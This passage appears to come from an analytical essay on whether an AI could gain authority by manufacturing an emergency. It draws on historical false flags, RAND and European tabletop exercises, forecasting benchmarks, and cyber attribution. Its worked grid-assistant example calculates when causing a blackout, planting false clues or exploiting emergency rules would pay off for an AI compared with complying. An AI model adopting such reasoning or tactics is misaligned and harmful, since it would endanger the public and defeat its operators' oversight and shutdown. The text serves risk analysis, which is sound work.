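It is also unclear how much of the increase the emergencies cause. The 2019 version compares a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A government that already wants to weaken the courts may be more likely to declare an emergency, and might have weakened them without one. The 2020 version puts more weight on emergencies as a way around democratic checks. Neither version separates manufactured emergencies from floods and wars, so the results are evidence about whether rulers keep emergency powers, but say little about whether rulers gain by causing the emergency.

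*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions. But an unlawful declaration can follow a real disaster, so this is not a count of manufactured crises.

Data on self-coups come closer to Yoon's case. In a self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully extends their power or term. Zhu compiled a dataset of self-coups from 1945 to 2024 for the thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, and describes them as frequent and often successful in post-communist countries and, in Africa, about as common as ordinary coups. For comparison, about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, according to figures Timoneda cites.

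A sitting leader has an advantage over a colonel attempting a coup because the leader already controls the ministries and the broadcaster and has at least formal command of the army. But a self-coup doesn't have to involve a crisis. Many of the Latin American cases in Zhu's thesis concern presidents seeking immediate re-election, and a president can get around a term limit without provoking a war. A high success rate for self-coups would therefore be evidence that holding office helps, but only weak evidence that a crisis does.

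### Whether the public rallies

A crisis might also increase public support for whoever manufactured it. Political scientists call a short-lived rise in a leader's popularity during an international dispute the rally-'round-the-flag effect. If these rallies were large and dependable, leaders would have a motive to start disputes abroad to gain support at home, which is the theory of diversionary war.

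The evidence that leaders gain support by manufacturing a crisis is poor. In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2024) used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to estimate how 46 militarized disputes between states affected approval of national leaders. On average, approval fell. The backlash was milder in some contexts, but they concluded that leaders can't count on a dispute to make them popular. *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, which reviews more than half a century of research, likewise concludes that leaders have few incentives to provoke crises.

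These natural experiments use a survey that was already under way when something unexpected happened, and compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after. This avoids many of the problems of comparing different countries or years. But The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* points out that the method works only for events that coincide with a survey. For example, the European Social Survey was collecting answers in France during the Charlie Hebdo attack, so researchers can study that attack, but they can't assume that the 2016 truck attack in Nice had the same effect.

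Terrorism seems to produce small rallies on average. Godefroidt combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found a statistically significant effect. It tended to be stronger in studies of Islamist violence, in research from the United States or Israel, and in studies that surveyed people at a single point in time. Studies of this last kind are weaker evidence of cause and effect, so the average may be somewhat too high.

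The large rally in this literature came from COVID-19. During the first 120 days of 2020, leaders outside the United States saw an average swing of 14 points in approval, while the US president gained only modestly (University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, 2020). *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports no comparable rally for the 2026 war with Iran, and nearly three months in, most Americans disapproved of how President Trump had handled the conflict.

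One explanation is that people rally around a leader who faces a disaster and punish one who seems to have chosen it. The studies don't test this directly, and a pandemic differs from a border clash in many other ways. If this explanation is right, concealment matters even before any investigation begins, because people may not rally if the crisis looks like the leader's own doing.

These surveys are limited evidence about Yoon, because a leader can gain power while losing popularity. Yoon needed a legal ground for martial law, and an attack might have supplied one however voters felt about him.

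### The cases nobody knows about

A manufactured crisis that fully succeeded would be on record as an accident, an enemy attack or a natural disaster. That makes it hard to estimate a success rate from history, and it isn't obvious whether an estimate would be too high or too low.

Historians could underestimate or overestimate how often manufactured crises succeed, depending on which ones they discover. Suppose people manufactured 100 crises and 40 of them worked (all the numbers here are invented). If historians discover 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures, they will know of 8 successes and 36 failures and put the success rate at 18%, when it is 40%. But failures can also go undiscovered. If historians discover only 10% of them, they will know of 8 successes and 6 failures and put the rate at 57%.

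The historical record can miss successes, because winners can block inquiries, as well as plans that came to nothing. Operation Northwoods stayed secret for 35 years partly because it was never carried out, and Yoon's drones might have stayed a rumor if he had not later sent soldiers into parliament. Much of what historians know about Mukden and Gleiwitz came out after Japan and Germany lost the war and the victors tried their officials. The known perpetrators are therefore mostly people who eventually lost power, whether or not the crisis was the reason.

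The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Writers cite Gleiwitz and the Reichstag fire because a world war and a dictatorship followed them, although Germany hardly needed Gleiwitz to start the war and the Reichstag fire may not have been manufactured. Few books cover minor failures, such as a provincial governor faking a riot and gaining nothing from it.

Statistical studies avoid some of this problem by starting from something visible, such as a declared emergency or a coup attempt. They still miss people who considered acting and decided against it. Zhu finds that the expected chance of success strongly influences whether anyone attempts a coup. The success rate among actual attempts is therefore probably higher than a randomly chosen plotter's chance of success.

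### What carries over to an AI

Almost everyone in these cases already held the office or command that the emergency would strengthen. Yoon could declare martial law, the Kwantung officers had troops, and Hitler was chancellor. An AI usually has no such position. If it causes a disaster, the extra power will by default go to a president, a general or a regulator, and the AI will gain only if that person shares some of it with the AI.

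The worked example shows roughly how much this matters. The weaker AI had a 0.4 chance of receiving the new authority, while for somebody like Yoon that chance is close to 1. Changing only this number raises the plan's chance of success from 0.06 to 0.15. The plan is then worth trying for anyone who values complying less than about 23% as much as lasting control, compared with about 11% for the AI.

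Exposure also hurts rulers less once they have won. In the example, exposure was always ruinous, but Japan kept Manchuria despite the League's findings. Suppose an office-holder who succeeds can ignore the investigators, so that exposure is ruinous only after a failure. The chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Half of the failures stay hidden, which has a probability of 0.35, and the threshold rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 46%. A human ruler could therefore have good reason to manufacture a crisis when an AI equally good at prediction and concealment would not.

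An AI that won only narrow authority would not get this protection. The grid assistant might gain full control of the power stations, but it would not control the police or the courts, and engineers who learned the truth a year later could still disconnect it. Officials may also respond differently when they suspect an AI rather than a person, and the human cases offer little guidance on that.

One exception is the grid assistant, which is something like an office-holder within its company because the emergency rules already let engineers hand it control. It resembles Yoon more than it resembles an AI with no formal role, though its office is far smaller. The power company could change this by rewriting its rules, for instance so that control passes to a different system or a second team of engineers. An AI could also work through a human leader who stands to gain. The leader would supply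 the office, but would also get the authority and might not share it.

An AI might have an advantage over Yoon in needing fewer accomplices. His operation needed a defense minister, a counterintelligence chief, a drone commander and the soldiers who flew the missions. It left notes on a phone, a record of objections and many people for investigators to question. An AI that could act through machines alone would leave fewer human witnesses, although its operators might have logs of what it did. But it would lack the soldiers Yoon had, who carried out an order because it came down from their president.

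## Predicting how institutions will respond

Yoon's drone operation produced no emergency because North Korea did not retaliate. An AI that manufactured a crisis would also depend on other people's reactions, and it would have to predict more of them. People would have to treat the event as an emergency, respond by handing over control of something, and give that control to the AI, even though the same emergency might lead them to switch the AI off.

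Suppose the grid assistant causes a blackout in one district. The company might take it for an ordinary fault, send a repair crew and never invoke its emergency rules. If it declares an emergency, it might call in extra engineers and run the power stations by hand. If it chooses automatic control instead, it might use a backup system and disconnect the assistant until somebody has checked it. The 0.6 in the worked example is an 80% chance that the company declares an emergency multiplied by a 75% chance that it then chooses automatic control. The assistant being the system that gets control is a separate link, with a chance of 0.4.

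The assistant's one advantage is that its company has written rules, whereas a government that improvises is harder to predict. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and recommended formal plans, regular drills and agreed triggers for emergency action. Such plans would probably help a government respond well, but they would also make its response easier for an AI to predict. That would be useful to the AI only if the plans gave AI systems more to do. If the first step were to disconnect those systems, the AI would gain nothing even from a perfect prediction.

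### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Some of the best evidence on how officials might respond comes from exercises at RAND, an American research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and participants needed no preparation. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, while a facilitator played the national security advisor.

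In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks were being reported abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players received confirmation that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

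The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

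An AI that hid its part in a crisis would still have to predict who would get the blame. A wrong guess could be disastrous for it. If the blame led to a war between the United States and China, for example, the power stations and data centers that the AI needs would be at risk.

Whoever was to blame, players wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolate data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs they tried to shut down suspect systems and cut critical infrastructure off from further attack. They doubted that the government could do this well, because they didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They still wanted to try, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.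 Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, every group also looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The players' most consistent reaction was to take machines out of service, and they began doing so before they knew that an AI was involved. That reaction would work against an AI trying to gain authority from a crisis of this kind.

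The evidence has serious limits, though. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had only one official among 12 people. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. The players had two hours and no real lives at stake. The purpose was to find out what information, tools and plans a government would need, rather than to predict what it would do.

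The scenario also left out the situation that would suit an AI best, in which a system the players already use and trust recommends that they give it more control. The agents in the game were unfamiliar to the players and made no offers. The exercises are therefore reasonable evidence about how officials treat machines they suspect, but weak evidence about how they treat a familiar assistant.

### Which way authority moves

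In every run of RAND's exercise, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying these quickly. Officials in such a crisis might therefore disconnect some AI systems and give more power to others. An AI that caused the crisis would gain only if officials trusted it to help with the defense, which seems unlikely if they suspected that model or its developer.

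In later exercises in Europe, officials hesitated over whether to act at all. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three sessions with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 policymakers played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. An AI that needed governments to declare an emergency could therefore do a great deal of damage without getting that declaration.

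The participants also found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer. The state had publicly funded the company, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The government also had no reliable way to test the model itself, so it depended on what the developer chose to reveal. In the second half of the exercise, a competitor appeared whose model anyone could download and run, and the government lost even the influence it had over the first company.

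This helps an AI that people already rely on, because they may leave it running when they should not. But the crisis plan requires more than keeping existing access. In this case, criminals misused FlowGPT. Nobody had a reason to give it new powers, and the participants' proposals included restricting access to it.

An AI choosing which crisis to manufacture would face a trade-off. Officials would most want an AI's help with events that move too fast for people and involve a lot of computers, but they would also be quickest to suspect a machine of causing those events. A flood would arouse much less suspicion, but officials would mostly need boats and helicopters rather than an AI's help.

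The 0.4 chance of receiving authority in the worked example may therefore be too high for an AI without a position like the grid assistant's. If the chance were 0.1, the plan's overall chance of success would fall from 0.06 to 0.015. The crisis would then be worth attempting only if complying gave the AI less than about 3% of the value of lasting control.

### AI forecasters and expert forecasters

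The best specialized AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about world events about as well as the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, giving every event a 50% chance scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, score 68.9, and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8, as Harford reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special preparation score over 61.

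In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Those questions often call for judgment about one-off events, so they are closer to what someone planning a crisis would need to predict than questions about, say, next month's share prices.

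Tournaments at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, support the same conclusion. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to be significant, and is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models were close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that the models could not compete with them.

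Older claims of parity are less trustworthy because many came from testing models on events that had already happened. The answers may have been in a model's training data or turned up in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, rejected such claims for this reason. The 2026 tournaments avoid the problem by using questions about future events.

The newer comparisons have also drawn objections. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, points out that the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench date from 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The company also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices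 it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and that none had clearly beaten the market prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. This suggests that part of the forecasters' skill comes from other people's work. An AI planning a crisis in secret would have less of that help, since no market can price the response to a blackout that only the AI knows is coming. The result doesn't show that people forecast better than machines, because the superforecasters didn't clearly beat the market prices either.

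An AI that forecast as well as superforecasters would still be far from reliable. Superforecasters score about as well as someone who gave a 69% chance to every event that later happened and a 31% chance to every event that didn't. Accuracy also varies with the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that giving language models news articles improved their forecasts in some fields and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and recent events, which largely make up the news in the first hours of an emergency.

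### Forecasting the effect of an action

An AI planning a crisis needs to know what officials will do if it causes a particular emergency, which is harder than predicting what they will do anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. A conditional question is about what is likely if something else happens, such as how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. A causal question is about whether the election result would change how the economy does. The answers can differ because a bad economy might itself cause the Democrats to win.

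Past crises could mislead an AI about how its own company would respond to one. Suppose most of the companies that switched to automatic control after blackouts had already been planning to. The AI would see blackouts followed by automation and might conclude that a blackout would persuade its own company to automate, even though that company has no such plans.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

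Causal forecasts are difficult to check because history runs only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. They ran a simulation up to a certain point, gave a language model a written report on it and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random events, to find the true probabilities. They tested 24 language models on a city-building game, a strategy game between five computer-controlled civilizations and an epidemic simulation.

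Every model overestimated rare events. In the city game, these events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The models did better with the epidemic. When asked how vaccination would change the number of infections, all 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

The strategy game is closest to the crisis planner's problem because its civilizations react to one another. For outcomes that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, no model's forecasts were as good as using the average from other games. The researchers also told the models one true fact about the later course of the game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a noticeable difference, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the revisions were often too large or too small, and across all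 questions the revised forecasts were on average no better than the originals.

These results probably understate what current AI can do, since the researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings. More capable models generally did better, although capability made little difference on ordinary questions about the strategy game. Real officials differ from computer-controlled civilizations in ways that could make them easier or harder to predict.

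An AI that forecasts badly might still try to manufacture a crisis, because overconfidence would make the plan more attractive to it without making the plan more likely to work. Suppose there is a 2% chance that officials would give the AI authority after a crisis, but the AI puts the chance at 20%, an error of about the size that many models made with rare events. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, the AI should attempt a crisis only if complying is worth less than about 0.6% of lasting control, but it would attempt one if complying were worth less than about 6%.

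### From experiments to decisions in a crisis

Language models are good at predicting how groups of people respond in experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies and asked them to predict the results. The results came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Using the average effect from other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

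The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for results that turned out to be harder to predict.

Other researchers use language models to simulate how particular people would answer. Vivalt describes work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used simulated answers to predict the results of survey experiments, mainly in psychology and political science. Chetty and colleagues built "digital twins" of people in job training to predict how they would have done without the training.

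An AI with these skills might predict fairly well how the public would react to a blackout or to a particular warning. That would help somewhat in predicting officials, since players in two of the RAND runs discussed the public's likely response when deciding what to do. But officials may still be harder to predict, because experiments measure averages over many people, where individual quirks largely cancel out, while a decision to hand over a power grid could depend on one tired manager.

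Vivalt's forecasts were also more accurate when the study plans were longer. In a study plan, an economist describes the treatment, the outcome and the people involved. Nobody writes such a description of a crisis in advance, and the manager's options may change while the AI is still working out which one they will choose.

Forecasters on ForecastBench can also learn from hundreds of resolved questions, while serious emergencies are rare and those in which officials might give authority to an AI have hardly any precedent. A single case provides very little evidence about which forecaster is better. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance that officials will hand over control, another gives 40%, and officials do hand it over, the odds that the first has the better model rise by only half.

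Older emergencies may also be a poor guide because attitudes to AI depend on what AI can do, which forecasters have trouble predicting. Alexander notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. An AI planning a crisis some months ahead would have to predict how officials will feel about systems that don't exist yet.

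People may also change their behavior because it has become predictable. Traders who act on a pattern in prices tend to destroy it. Similarly, a regulator who noticed that companies gave AI systems control after every blackout might forbid the practice, or investigate why there were so many blackouts.

However, an AI can sometimes influence what it is trying to predict. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's remark that you can be sure where a person will be tomorrow only if you make them go there. The grid assistant writes the recommendations that the engineers read, so it only has to predict whether they are likely to follow its advice, not what they would think of automatic control without it. An AI without an advisory role would have to predict far more.

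### The argument from chaos

There may also be limits to prediction that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaotic systems, in which the uncertainty left by any imperfect measurement grows exponentially with time. Weather forecasts, the standard example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days a detailed simulation is less accurate than the average weather for that time of year.

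Heninger (2023) works through a simpler case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time a pinball hits one of the disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5¹², or roughly 240 million times, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise would allow only about four more bounces of prediction, because four bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5⁴, or 625.

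Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos may also make some human behavior unpredictable. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions. If this makes some of a person's reactions unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find that person harder to manipulate. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also from AI Impacts, applies this to stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes one person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends in disaster. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because somewhere along it the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

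A crisis plan would fail for the same reason if it depended on a particular official saying a particular thing on the ninth day, but few sensible plans need that much precision. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict a chaotic system's statistics, such as the usual weather for a time of year, even when they can't predict its exact course. They add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. It is unclear whether governments are like this, and evidence that a neuron can behave chaotically is far from enough to show that a cabinet does.

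Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that intelligence helps make wanted outcomes more likely even without exact prediction. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Likewise, a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. The grid assistant doesn't need to know which engineer will propose automatic control, or when, if somebody ends up proposing it in most of the likely discussions.

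*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence couldn't do much better would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The essay also points out that control can make a chaotic system predictable. A double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically, will stay upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

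Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more moderate version of the argument, which AI Impacts discusses. They claim that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where everybody relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks that extra intelligence probably brings smaller gains in chaotic conditions, but doubts that this would let people with narrow AI tools compete with a superintelligence. On that view, an AI would have some advantage over Yoon in predicting what a government would do months ahead, though a smaller one than its other abilities might suggest.

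A planner can also adjust as events unfold. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran a war game about Taiwan in which members of Congress played the United States and an AI agent played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent tried to predict the American moves and shifted its effort in each round towards areas that the Americans had left exposed. This was only one game, and the agent may have relied more on observation than on foresight, because it responded after the Americans had set up their defenses. But a planner that gets several moves can often do well enough by observing and responding.

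One LessWrong commenter pointed out, however, that you have to keep adjusting, because a chaotic system stops doing what you want once you lose contact with it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control, for instance by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. Another commenter noted that other people are also trying to influence events, and may correct for a disturbance before it has much effect.

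If an AI has to hide its part in a crisis, investigators might find any further intervention it makes. Suppose the weaker AI in the worked example raises its chance of getting the response it wants from 0.6 to 0.9 by adjusting as it goes. If the extra activity left no trace, a crisis would be worth attempting whenever complying was worth less than about 15% of lasting control, up from 11% without the adjustments. But if the extra activity lowered the AI's chance of escaping identification from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold would fall back to 11%.

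## Causing a crisis without being identified

The worked example gives the weaker AI an even chance of causing a crisis without being identified. How realistic this is depends on how investigators find out who caused something (attribution), how sure people must be before they act, and what traces the AI leaves. Those traces differ from the ones a human conspirator leaves.

### From technical traces to a named culprit

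Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. On the tactical level, analysts work out how an attack happened from malicious code, network records and the times of events. On the operational level, they combine these traces with intelligence and knowledge of past attacks, and ask who had the necessary skill and access. On the strategic level, political leaders decide who was responsible, why they did it and what to do about it. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", since the outcome depends partly on the political stakes.

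Suppose the grid assistant has caused a blackout. Technicians find that three power stations shut down within a minute of one another because each received an instruction it should not have. The company then lists everyone who could have sent those instructions, which might include the assistant, an engineer, or an outsider using an engineer's account. An intelligence agency may know whether foreign hackers were in the network that week.

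Someone will eventually ask who gained from the crisis. The assistant's motive becomes visible when it receives new authority, which is also when it most needs to look innocent. But the motive is weak evidence that the assistant caused the crisis, because the emergency rules would have given an honest assistant the same authority.

Even when investigators know who caused a crisis, they may not say so publicly. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that security companies produce much useful evidence but don't necessarily have a reason to accuse anyone in public, or the power to punish the culprit. Governments often rely on intelligence that they won't publish, so outsiders can't judge their accusations. This reluctance to go public helps a foreign state more than it would help an AI, because a company that privately concluded that its assistant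 had caused a blackout could disconnect it without accusing anybody.

Attribution of cyberattacks has improved. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, says it is still tedious, but that investigators have traced much of the significant activity. However, the scale and sophistication of an operation may become weaker clues to who carried it out. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on large cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage. If that is right, a large and skilful operation will no longer point to one of a few governments, and investigators will have to consider more suspects, including AI systems.

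### The false clue in Olympic Destroyer

Shortly before the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled display monitors, Wi-Fi and the official website. Researchers noticed similarities to earlier attacks, and IT Pro reports that suspicion fell almost immediately on groups in North Korea, Russia and China.

Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, found samples of the Olympic Destroyer malware at several South Korean ski resorts but could not tell from the code who had written it. Programs built with certain tools contain a hidden record of those tools, called a Rich header, which can help identify the author. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky's system for comparing malware then matched the header in Olympic Destroyer to the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

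Other evidence did not fit Lazarus, so the investigators re-examined the header and concluded that somebody had forged it to frame the group. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) calls the forgery very sophisticated. The company presented its findings on 8 March, about a month after the attack. One of its researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (Reuters, *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*).

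The best clue linking North Korea to the Olympic Destroyer attack misled experts for about a month, until Kaspersky showed that it had been planted. Kaspersky did not establish who was responsible. An official accusation came only in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, when the British government publicly blamed Russia in a statement listed in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

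An AI that planted a false clue might get a similar delay. A month could be long enough to receive emergency authority, but the AI would want to keep it for much longer. The clue would also give investigators more evidence to examine, and once they recognized it as a forgery, they would know the blackout was deliberate. It could also be dangerous if people believed the clue. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) notes that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war, and RAND's exercises suggest that officials' choice of response depends heavily on whom they blame.

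### How much proof people need

How much proof people need before acting against a suspect depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *W* be the loss from acting against an innocent suspect and *M* the loss from leaving a guilty one alone. If the suspect is guilty with probability *p*, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W* and doing nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*).

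The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means *W* is ten times *M*, a criminal court should convict only when guilt is more than about 91% likely. Courts don't calculate like this, but they do demand strong evidence, which the accused can challenge.

A government has no single standard of proof for responding to an attack. It might issue a warning on moderate evidence, impose sanctions on stronger evidence and want near-certainty before using force. It can also use secret intelligence that would never be presented in court.

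A company needs much less evidence to switch off a model than prosecutors need to convict a person. Suppose that disconnecting an innocent grid assistant costs the company 1 unit, mostly in overtime for engineers, and leaving a saboteur connected costs 20. The company should disconnect the assistant once the chance of guilt passes 1/21, or about 5%. It doesn't need a trial, and it can reconnect the assistant if the suspicion proves wrong. A power company could therefore act within hours of suspecting its assistant, whereas prosecutors took about a year to charge Yoon over the drone flights.

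The threshold rises if the company depends on the assistant. During a blackout, losing it might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, and the company should then wait to switch it off until guilt is about 33% likely. This protection lasts only until the power is back, but it is probably the best one an emergency gives an AI, because people may be most reluctant to switch it off just when they have most reason to be suspicious.

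### Several suspects and one attack

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers who know that the defender may blame someone else. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party. After seeing a signal that points to a culprit but may be wrong, it decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

Evidence against an AI is less convincing when another suspect is more likely to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only a foreign state or an AI could have caused a blackout, and that the evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. If the two are equally likely to attack, evidence against the AI makes it 70% likely to be guilty. If the state becomes four times as likely to attack as the AI, the same evidence makes the AI only 0.7/(0.7 + 4 × 0.3), or about 37%, likely to be guilty. A government that retaliates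 against the more likely culprit would then blame the state every time, even when the evidence pointed to the AI.

If a state were blamed for the AI's attacks, the AI could attack without fear of retaliation. The state would be punished for attacks it had not made, so it would gain less by holding back. Baliga and colleagues show that one attacker's aggression makes the others look less suspicious, which encourages them to attack too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

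Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that getting better at identifying attackers isn't enough, and that some improvements backfire in the model. For example, a defender that insists on too much certainty will retaliate less often, and attackers will take advantage of that. But *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* warns that retaliating after every attack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict. It recommends retaliating strongly when the information is good and accepting that some attacks will go unpunished.

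The model only partly applies to an AI. An AI would be safer in a world full of human saboteurs, because people would be more likely to blame them. But while a government that suspects both Russia and China can't easily punish both, a company can often switch off every AI system it suspects. Doing so removes much of the protection an AI gets from doubt about who is responsible, though it also shuts down systems that did nothing wrong.

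In principle, shutting down innocent systems could make matters worse, because an AI that expects to lose everything anyway has less reason to behave. The worked example suggests this effect is fairly small. For the weaker AI, a crisis is worth attempting if complying is worth less than about 0.107. If the company permanently shuts it down in 30% of cases where nobody identifies a culprit, the AI's chance of getting through the investigation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the threshold falls to about 0.061.

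An innocent AI would run the same 30% risk whenever somebody else caused a crisis. Even if such a crisis were certain, an AI that would otherwise get 0.1 from complying would still get 0.07. That is above the new threshold, so the AI would comply, whereas without the shutdown policy it would have tried to cause a crisis.

### How long people keep secrets

Human conspirators also risk being exposed by one another. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of how long a conspiracy can last. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* lists the model's three inputs: the chance that any one person reveals the secret, the number of people who know it, and how that number changes over time.

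To estimate how likely a conspirator is to reveal the secret, Grimes used three real conspiracies, including the US surveillance program Prism, which Edward Snowden exposed. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*, he deliberately overestimated how many people had known and how long they had kept quiet, to get a best case for the conspirators. The result was about four in a million per person per year.

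If the number of people stays at *N* and each has the same independent chance *p* of talking each year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). The second row of the table uses a much higher, invented leak rate for comparison.

| Yearly chance that one person talks | 10 people, 1 year | 10 people, 10 years | 1,000 people, 1 year | 1,000 people, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
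| 4 in a million (Grimes) | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 (invented) | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

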